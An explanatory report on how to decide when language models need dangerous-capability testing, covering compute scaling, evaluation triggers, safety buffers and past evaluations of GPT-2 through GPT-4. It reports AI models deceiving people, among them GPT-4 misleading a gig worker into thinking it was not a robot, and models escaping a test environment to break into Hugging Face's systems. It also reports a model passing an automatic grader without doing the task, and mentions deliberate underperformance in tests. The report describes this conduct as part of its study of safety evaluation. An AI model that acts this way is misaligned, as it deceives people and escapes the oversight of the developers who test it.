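# When a language model becomes capable enough to need safety testing: GPT-4-class models compared with earlier systems

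## Language models, dangerous capabilities and the first safety tests

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Before releasing some of them, developers test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying the model itself to new servers. These tests are slow and need scarce experts, so someone has to choose which models to test. In 2023 the evaluators who had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 used it as the threshold. They considered smaller models no concern and thought clearly more capable ones needed a close check. Models much more capable than GPT-4 have appeared since, and developers and regulators still need a rule for when testing starts.

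### Training, compute and benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, describes two stages of training. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In the second, human raters judge the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Most of the model's ability seems to come from the first stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions of GPT-4 from before and after the second stage did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. So if a model has a dangerous ability, it probably has it before the developer trains it to refuse anything.

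Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It matters because a model's general quality depends on it in a fairly regular way. Developers measure prediction error with a quantity called loss, and OpenAI modelled GPT-4's final loss as

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is training compute, *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants. *b* is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate.

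Particular skills are harder to forecast. OpenAI tried a similar curve on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and got good predictions for most of them. But the method only works on problems that even the small models solve at least once in many attempts, because nobody can estimate a success rate that is close to zero. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Many dangerous capabilities are likely to resemble those 15, with small models failing every time until some larger one succeeds. On some other tasks, models got worse as they grew, though GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of these. Developers can therefore use compute to predict a model's general capability fairly well, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the model can do some specific harmful thing, so someone has to test for that.

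Researchers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects; GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and their results are easy to compare, but the questions can end up in a model's training text. OpenAI discovered that GPT-4's training data included parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, and excluded that benchmark from its results.

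### From text to action

On its own, a language model only returns text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model can take an action, see the result and choose the next action. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, tested GPT-4's ability to act independently. Beth Barnes described her ARC team's setup in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. A program on a cloud server sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model, which ran on a different server, sent back text, and the program executed any commands in it. The program also let the model reason in writing before acting and delegate parts of the job to copies of itself.

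The loop lets an agent do research by looking up missing facts and planning its next step around what it finds. A model without the loop can still summarise a document or answer a short question from what it learned in training. This complicates safety testing because the agent's abilities depend on both the model and its tools. Barnes pointed out that capabilities might look very different a year after a test, even if the developer changed nothing, because other people had built better tools.

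### Capability and inclination

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of test, because a model that can do harm may have no tendency to do it. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model is able to do something harmful, and alignment evaluations check whether it is inclined to. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money and runs further copies of itself. The risks it covers are harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

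*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it substantially weakens a barrier that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a reader without centrifuges still can't enrich uranium. A state with a nuclear programme could get much more out of the same explanation. A full evaluation therefore has to specify who is using the model and what they already have.

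In 2023, Barnes gave practical reasons for concentrating on a model's capability, even though its inclination matters too. Methods for making models behave well were too unreliable to count as protection, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will try later. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well because it was being tested. None of these problems matters if the model cannot do the harmful thing. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend.

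When a model fails a safety test, it can be hard to tell whether it is unable to do the task or is refusing. Dangerous capability and loss of control also sometimes occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the case as an early example of both problems in the same event.

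### How OpenAI checked its models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI nevertheless declined to release the full model, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released a much smaller version, calling the decision an experiment and acknowledging that it might turn out to be wrong.

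*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the announcement. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave outside research groups access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories generated by the models, having picked the most readable outputs by hand. Readers found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

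The feared ability was therefore at least partly real, but Solaiman and colleagues found much less evidence of the feared misuse. They saw some discussion of it, which had declined by May, very few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. They added that state-backed groups would have been difficult to detect. The staged release could also work only for a limited time, because other researchers could rebuild the model from the published description. One group of students did so and published the result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of the staged release as being to gain time, which seems the right standard for judging it.

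GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task, such as translation or three-digit arithmetic, from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) included an analysis of how people might misuse it. Groups of about 80 Americans read short news articles, some written by people and some by a model, and guessed which were which. They were right 86% of the time when the model was a deliberately bad one and 52% of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was also 52% for GPT-3 when the articles were around 500 words long.

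Brown and colleagues called this a concerning milestone, but judged that low- and mid-skilled attackers posed no immediate threat. They had monitored forums and found few experiments with language models since GPT-2's release, and no successful use. They also consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and the analysts saw no discernible change in those groups' operations. The main obstacle was unreliability, because a disinformation bot that produces nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its output, which limits the scale of the operation. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their assessment depended on this weakness, which later models might not share.

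GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in the top tenth and could take images as input as well as text. It still solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launch. More than 50 outside experts probed the model in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. ARC tested early versions for power-seeking, specifically the ability to replicate and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. These tests examined what the model might do by itself, whereas the worry with GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been the text and what people might do with it.

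### Why developers cannot test everything

It would be unreasonable to give every language model the six months and 50 experts that GPT-4 got, even though that would be the simplest rule. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3 for a single paper, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and each would have needed the same treatment.

Skilled labour is a large part of the cost. Barnes said that most of her team's work went into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The testers set a task, watch how the model fails, and ask whether it would have succeeded with a slightly different tool. If so, they supply the tool and try again. Sometimes a person picks the best of several outputs, or corrects a specific kind of mistake to see whether there is a deeper one behind it. A test is much cheaper without this work, but the testers are much more likely to miss a bad result.

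Testers also need access, which the developer controls. ARC could not train GPT-4 further for its tasks and never had the version that OpenAI released. GPT-2's outside partners got access only after "extensive negotiation", according to Solaiman and colleagues. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that auditors who share unflattering results may appear to be putting their early access at risk, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. There were also few auditors to choose from, and Shevlane and colleagues described the supply of independent ones in 2023 as under-developed.

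Some tests need special facilities. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund secure cyber ranges (closed networks for practising attacks) and controlled biological facilities. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of help from mid-2025 AI models on multi-stage biological work. The trial needed many people and a lot of laboratory time to test one capability, and by autumn 2026 the models it used were no longer the strongest.

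All of this delays release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Developers may also have to repeat their tests, since Shevlane and colleagues want evaluations during training, before release and after significant updates. A developer who did all this for a model that can barely hold a conversation would take experts away from testing a model that might be dangerous.

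Safety testing needs an evaluation trigger, a condition that requires a developer to run full dangerous-capability evaluations on any model that meets it. Whoever writes the trigger has to decide which models it should catch, whether to judge them by training compute or measured capability, and when the obligation begins. A trigger that is too low wastes the time of scarce testers, while one that is too high, or that takes effect only at public release, can leave a dangerous model untested.

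### How far the frontier has moved

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the term applies to different models each year. "GPT-4-class" refers to a fixed level of general capability, roughly that of GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023, regardless of who made the model or when. In 2023, both terms described the same models.

OpenAI's newer models score well above GPT-4 on general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's new flagship 167. The index does not directly measure danger, but Astra's 41-point lead over GPT-4 is large, since GPT-5 led GPT-4 by only 24 points. OpenAI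 says Astra can help install and test software autonomously and troubleshoot problems it sees on a screen. It reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

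## The level at which testing starts and the level at which a model is dangerous

Whoever sets an evaluation trigger needs a rough idea of the danger threshold, the level of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless safeguards are in place. The trigger should be set well below that threshold, so that testing starts while there is still a margin of safety. People arguing about which models to test often confuse these two levels with each other and with a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm people are willing to accept.

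### What each threshold is for

A model can need safety testing even if it turns out not to be dangerous. GPT-4 may well not be dangerous, but people know this largely because ARC and OpenAI's outside experts tested it. A developer who tested only models already known to be dangerous would skip the test for every model until one did some damage. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). The Act classes these models as posing "systemic risk", but crossing the threshold shows only that a model took a lot of computing to train, not that regulators have found it dangerous.

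People also confuse the danger threshold, which concerns what a model can do, with the risk threshold, which concerns how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but only twenty vetted researchers can use it. The model may be over the danger threshold even though the risk is tiny. The confusion becomes dangerous if the developer later cites the low risk as a reason to let anyone download the model, because the low risk depended on restricted access.

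A risk can be small enough to tolerate and still be worth reducing. UK nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A test that might reveal a dangerous model is a measure of this kind. Arguing that no test is needed because the chance of disaster is only one in 10,000, and society accepts chances like that, confuses the trigger for testing with the risk threshold.

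Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using each type of threshold for a different purpose. They would use a training compute threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is easy to measure and to forecast early but is a very imperfect guide to risk. Capability is a better guide, so they would use capability thresholds, which correspond to danger thresholds here, to decide when a developer must add safeguards or pause. A risk threshold would in principle be the best basis for that decision because it concerns the harm itself, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

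US aviation uses a risk threshold under which the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from a long record of flights and component failures, but nobody has a comparable record for biological attacks planned with AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for mostly considering whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and ignoring how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

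Inconsistent terminology makes the distinction harder to follow. In 2023 OpenAI defined levels by what a model can do but called them "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues reclassify them as capability thresholds.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

The safety buffer is the gap that a developer or regulator deliberately leaves between the evaluation trigger and the danger threshold. Beth Barnes told Filan in the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that people use "buffer" for two different problems. One is determining whether a much larger training run is safe before committing money to it. The other is that people may discover new abilities in an existing model after working on it for a while. A buffer has to cover both and leave time to prepare safeguards.

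The size of the buffer follows from a short calculation if capability has a scale. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Barnes's ARC team, publishes these figures. Suppose danger begins at a horizon of *H* hours. A model has a horizon of *h* hours today, and better elicitation may later multiply that by *k*. Preparing safeguards, together with the gap between one round of tests and the next, takes *L* months. If ability doubles every *d* months, the developer's models will improve by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. To stay below the danger threshold throughout, *h* × *k* × 2^(L/d) has to be less than *H*, so testing must start at

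$$h_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{H}{k \times 2^{L/d}}$$

Let *H* be 40 hours, roughly a working week, let *k* be 2 and let *L* be 6 months. If ability doubles every four months, six months of progress multiplies it by about 2.8, and testing has to start at about 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 1.8 and testing can wait until about 11 hours. Both doubling times come from trends that METR has used. The values of *H* and *k* are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them:

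| Assumptions | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| H = 40 hours, k = 2, L = 6 months | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| H = 20 hours, otherwise the same | 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| k = 4, otherwise as in the first row | 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| L = 12 months, otherwise as in the first row | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| H = 160 hours, otherwise as in the first row | 28 hours | 44 hours |

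*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 7-hour trigger is about 120 times GPT-4's horizon and about twice GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.6 is past both the 7-hour and the 11-hour triggers, so its developer would have to run a full evaluation. Doubling its horizon to allow for better elicitation gives about 24 hours, which is below the 40-hour danger level, so on these assumptions the model is not dangerous.

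A developer who first ran full tests on a model with a 12-hour horizon would still be late. At these rates of progress, a successor with a 20-hour horizon would arrive in about three to five months, and better elicitation alone could raise its horizon to 40 hours. The example allows six months for preparation and the gap between tests, so the successor would arrive before that time was up.

These comparisons are rough because METR changed its method. Its new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The January figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate the correction. GPT-4 stays far below the 11-hour trigger despite these changes, but a 12-hour estimate is too close to the trigger for the difference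 to mean much. In another post from METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure warns that people overstate its precision and that it does not measure how long an AI can work alone.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it projected the model's horizon six months ahead and compared the result with the danger threshold, instead of lowering the threshold to find a trigger. The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR combined the uncertainty in that figure with the uncertainty in the growth rate, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model about two months earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little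 for the dangers it was considering, which were a tenfold speed-up of AI research and models that copy themselves and evade shutdown.

METR made that judgement because agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. The judgement is some evidence that *H* is above 20 hours for those two dangers, but little evidence about biological weapons, which METR did not assess. The projection also assumed no sudden breakthrough. Claude Opus 4.6, from a different developer, came close to the 13-hour figure by February, but METR had changed its task set by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

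There is less evidence on *k*. Before GPT-4's release, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than the testers had. The gains were at the low end of what the team expected, but Barnes did not rule out some trick that would make GPT-4 far more capable. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried two other agent programs and found no improvement. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but did not independently verify this. A developer that hasn't disclosed better methods could therefore make *k* look smaller than it is.

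*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises building margins of safety into thresholds because estimates of risk and of safeguards are uncertain. With the formula, people can argue about the size of the margin. Anyone who wants testing to start later has to say whether they think danger begins at a higher capability level, elicitation adds less capability, preparation is quicker or progress is slower.

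### When a test is worth its cost

The buffer calculation takes no account of money. A full evaluation is worth paying for when

$$p \times q \times A > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the test detects a dangerous model, *A* is the loss that a warning would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the test. If the chance of danger is one in 10,000, the test detects a dangerous model half the time, and a warning would prevent a loss of $10 billion, then *pqA* is $500,000, and the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

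*A* includes only loss that someone would prevent. If a developer will release the model whatever the result, *A* is zero and the test wastes money. The cost, *c*, includes more than computing. Barnes thought the most realistic evaluation might be a task that lasts several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which is much less than $500,000. Expert labour and a delayed release can cost far more. When testers are scarce, *c* also includes what they would have found by testing another model instead.

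The probability *p* is hard to estimate. The same test is worth up to $5 million if *p* is one in 1,000, but only $50,000 if it is one in 100,000. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree by that factor of 100, and there is no record of past disasters to show who is right. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes either depend on debatable assumptions or produce a very broad range. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a loss of $200 billion would justify spending $10 million at the original odds.

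The rule is more useful in reverse, for working out how unlikely danger must be before a test is not worth running. If a test costs $1 million, catches danger half the time and could avert a $10 billion loss, skipping it makes sense only if the chance of danger is below one in 5,000. That was probably easy to believe about GPT-2, and harder to believe about a model that can already do several hours of skilled work. Defending that belief requires some evidence about the model, preferably from something cheaper than the full test.

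### Screening with easier tests

A screening test takes less work than a full evaluation and should flag a model earlier. Suppose the danger is that a model could break into a company's network without help. The screening test might split the job into steps and supply hints. A model that fails with the hints will almost certainly fail without them, so the developer can put off the full evaluation. If the model passes, it may still be harmless, but the developer now has to run the full evaluation to find out.

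The easier version can also be more informative. A model far below the danger threshold and a slightly better successor both score close to zero on the full test, so the developer can't tell how fast its models are approaching the threshold. On the easier version, their scores differ. Evaluators sometimes call the alarm level on a screening test a yellow line, and the level that requires serious safeguards a red line.

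Screening is less secure when the quick test is a different kind of task from the real job, such as a set of multiple-choice questions about network security. The developer then has to know how scores on the questions relate to success at the real job. If that relationship is unpredictable, the developer has to set the yellow line lower and will run more full evaluations that find nothing. Developers face the same trade-off if they put less effort into elicitation, because they then need a bigger buffer. Even so, it would be unwise to leave out further training, written reasoning and basic tools, because they can make a large difference to what the model can do.

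A developer also needs a harder test to use once a model crosses the yellow line. If that full evaluation isn't ready, the developer has to be prepared to pause until it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that it scored too near the top for them to show much more. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their opinions have some value because they had worked with the model, but a survey of employees is a weak substitute for a test with a known pass mark.

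Barnes described two ways of placing a yellow line. Evaluators can define the red line first and subtract a buffer. Or they can build the hardest test that they are still confident a model will pass before it becomes dangerous, and move the line up as they learn to build harder ones. The second way suits the field today, because tests close to the red line are difficult to make. One of METR's tasks required the sort of improvement that a top research engineer might achieve in a day. An engineer from Anthropic tried it and got no score, after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. A model could also fail such a task for reasons that reveal little about its ability.

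She thought the biggest obstacle to measuring buffers was the lack of a good scale for dangerous capability. Such a scale would have to include dangerous levels of capability, and its steps would have to represent equal increases in capability. Researchers can predict how a model's loss falls with more compute, but they do not know how that loss relates to risk.

### Dividing effort between near and distant dangers

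Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between tests near the frontier, which show what current models can do, and tests for severe capabilities that no model may have yet. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this choice in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, *y*, and let the true danger of AI systems, *y_t*, rise over time. Tests at each level have a detection rate, *r(y)*, which is higher where evaluators have invested more. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. Tests above the true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

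If the danger threshold is at *y\**, the chance that the tests have failed to notice the crossing by the time the true level reaches *y_t* is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the detection rate between the threshold and the true level. Only tests in that range can reveal the crossing, so sensitive tests below the threshold do not reduce the chance of missing it.

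In the worked example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. A weak set of tests, with a constant detection rate of about 0.5, misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. When it does detect the crossing, it does so 1.5 steps of AI progress late on average. A set four times as sensitive is 0.5 steps late. Bova and colleagues then suppose that the evaluators run out of resources for harder tests, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The stronger set still misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weaker one now misses it 40% of the time. If the danger threshold is above the level where the detection rate drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

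Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between severe capabilities and those near the frontier, but they do not derive a best ratio. They found that evaluators who test only for a distant threshold cannot see the trend towards it, may mistake the lack of results for safety, and may cut their budgets just as danger approaches. If they set the threshold too high, harm can occur before any test detects the danger. Evaluators who test only near the frontier choose their next tests using their last estimate, which was probably too low, so the errors accumulate.

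The timing of investment in testing also matters. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back under competitive pressure. The early tests track danger well for a while, and the estimates improve, but the error rises sharply around the threshold once AI systems become too capable for the tests to measure. Starting late is also a problem because evaluators have less time to build tests and less information about what to test for.

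These numbers are all illustrative. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out detection rates from real evaluations by METR or Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Real danger has more than one dimension, and real tests do produce false alarms. A model that deliberately underperforms would lower the detection rate where it matters most. The qualitative point about sparse testing above the frontier still seems sound, because a test has to exist before it can detect anything.

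Late detection also affects the buffer, because a delay in noticing a capability uses up time the developer needed for safeguards. In the example with a 40-hour danger threshold and a four-month doubling time, a two-month delay would raise *L* from six months to eight and lower the trigger from about 7 hours to 5.

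## What tests found in GPT-4 and in the models before it

GPT-4 is a sensible place to start safety testing only if it differed from earlier models in ways that matter for safety. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested it for autonomous replication, hacking, deception and help with weapons. It failed at autonomous replication. It was much better than its predecessor at hacking but only slightly better at simple deception. Only ARC's first tests and OpenAI's expert review came early enough to inform the threshold that evaluators set in 2023. The later studies help show whether that threshold was reasonable.

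### ARC's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could keep themselves running by getting money, renting a server, copying themselves to it and avoiding shutdown. The testers prompted the model to gain power and become hard to shut down, so the test could not show whether a model would adopt such a goal unprompted.

The model first wrote plans for the whole task or for part of it, such as earning money, and the testers judged whether each plan could plausibly work. Then they had the model carry out single steps, for example using the money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a server. At each step, a researcher ran the model's commands on a real server and added the results to the prompt. For tasks on the web, the researcher sometimes acted as the browser. When the model failed, the testers corrected some of its mistakes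 and let it continue.

Some steps would have been illegal if done for real, so the testers simulated them. The targets of phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password) were ARC employees playing a role or people who had agreed to take part. Sometimes the testers told the model that an identity theft had worked, although none had taken place, and watched what it did next. A few outsiders dealt with the model without knowing it, including a gig worker whom GPT-4 misled into thinking it was not a robot. An ARC employee supervised those exchanges and could take over.

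ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but OpenAI reasonably called the assessment preliminary. The versions ARC tested had a shorter context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and solved problems less well than the version OpenAI released, which limited their performance. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, fine-tuned (trained further) for the tasks, to judge these abilities reliably. The help ARC's testers gave the model strengthens the finding, though, because a model that fails even after a person has fixed some of its mistakes is probably a long way from succeeding alone.

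OpenAI's account gives no results for GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. The tests are therefore evidence of how far GPT-4 was from being dangerous in early 2023, but not of how much it had improved on GPT-3.5.

### Four agents on twelve tasks

ARC's evaluators followed up with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), for which they built four agents and tested each on a fixed list of twelve tasks. Two agents used the released GPT-4, one of them with fewer tools. A third used the early GPT-4, and the fourth used Claude 1.3. The agents completed 9 of the 48 combinations of agent and task. They completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

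The evaluators also compared early GPT-4 with the released version on a pilot set of tasks, and the released version completed a few more. OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, without aiming to make it more autonomous. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* presents this as a possible example of fine-tuning making a model better at replication. A few extra tasks don't support a stronger claim, but they suggest that tests run before training is complete may underestimate the released model. Exam scores may miss this kind of improvement, since the further training had left GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams unchanged.

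A year later, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o still failed at tasks such as renting computing power and loading an open-source language model onto it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials. In most trials the model completed individual steps, such as logging into a remote machine. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but people who read the records found that the model had not done the task. In one case it had set up a web server of the right form without connecting a language model to it.

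By 2025, models were doing well on the component tasks of self-replication. RepliBench divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, including passing identity checks, getting computing power and evading detection. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks such benchmarks, lists a RepliBench score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. That page had not been updated for 13 months, so it omits newer models. GPT-4o's record also shows that a good score on component tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. METR still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be well short of copying itself and evading shutdown. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved much of what ARC had looked for in GPT-4.

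### Hacking websites and exploiting known flaws

Two studies from the University of Illinois contain the clearest comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested ten models on 15 security flaws in test websites cut off from real users. The researchers rated four flaws easy, six medium and five hard. Each model ran as an agent with a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web security, and had five tries of up to ten minutes at each flaw. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited if any of the five tries worked, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

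GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws and GPT-3.5 exploited one. The other eight were open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and they exploited none. GPT-4 succeeded in 32 of 75 individual attempts and GPT-3.5 in 2 of 75. GPT-4 exploited all the easy flaws, five of the medium ones and two of the hard ones.

Fang and colleagues also ran the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one, which held no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the 50 had flaws, so the agent's success rate is unknown, but the result suggests that 11 out of 15 is a poor guide to how the agent would have done on the open internet.

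The second study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), used 15 flaws from real software. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known but some users have not yet fixed. Public databases describe such flaws, usually without explaining how to exploit them. When given the descriptions, an agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws. GPT-3.5, the same eight open models and two widely used security scanners exploited none, although the scanners could not run on some of the software.

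Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws. It identified five of them but could exploit just one of those. So the agent was much better at using a known weakness than at finding a new one. The ability to exploit known flaws still matters, because it often takes time after a flaw is announced for everyone to install the fix. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert. They meant these as rough figures, and the human one is based on a guess that each flaw takes half an hour's work.

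Security specialists hired by OpenAI had been much less impressed a year or so earlier. They found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building ways to exploit them. Overall, they judged its hacking abilities "not vastly superior to previous generations" of language models, so a reader in March 2023 would have concluded that GPT-4 had changed little.

The two accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI's experts thought GPT-4 worse than existing tools at discovering new flaws, which fits the Illinois agents' single success without descriptions of the flaws. The experts also blamed GPT-4's limited context, and the Illinois agents used a later version of the model. Fang and colleagues give that version's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had seen no text, as November 2023, eight months after OpenAI released the original. The agents also had a loop, tools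 and a detailed prompt. The published results don't show how much the later version, the loop, the tools and the prompt each contributed, because nobody ran the March 2023 model in the 2024 set-up. But a developer who had relied on the expert review alone would have underestimated what people could do with GPT-4 a year later, and a safety buffer has to allow for this kind of gain from better elicitation.

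By 2026, as the Hugging Face case made plain, the question had moved on from test websites to the systems of real companies.

### Deception in stories, games and simulated trades

Deception matters for testing because a model that can mislead people might also mislead its testers. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models for a basic ability to deceive, using short written scenarios. In one, a burglar asks which room holds an expensive item. The prompt gives the model the answer and the goal of preventing the theft, and the model has to point to one of two rooms. Hagendorff wrote eight basic scenarios, half about understanding false beliefs and half about creating them. Each had 120 variants, and a second round reversed the order of the options, for a total of 1,920 items.

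GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer 98% of the time in the version with the burglar's question and 100% in a version with a misleading label on a box. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 90% and 98%. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 averaged 63%, and GPT-2 averaged 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Hagendorff treats the GPT-3 result as chance too. With several hundred items, 63% looks slightly better than chance, although the variants are so similar that they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

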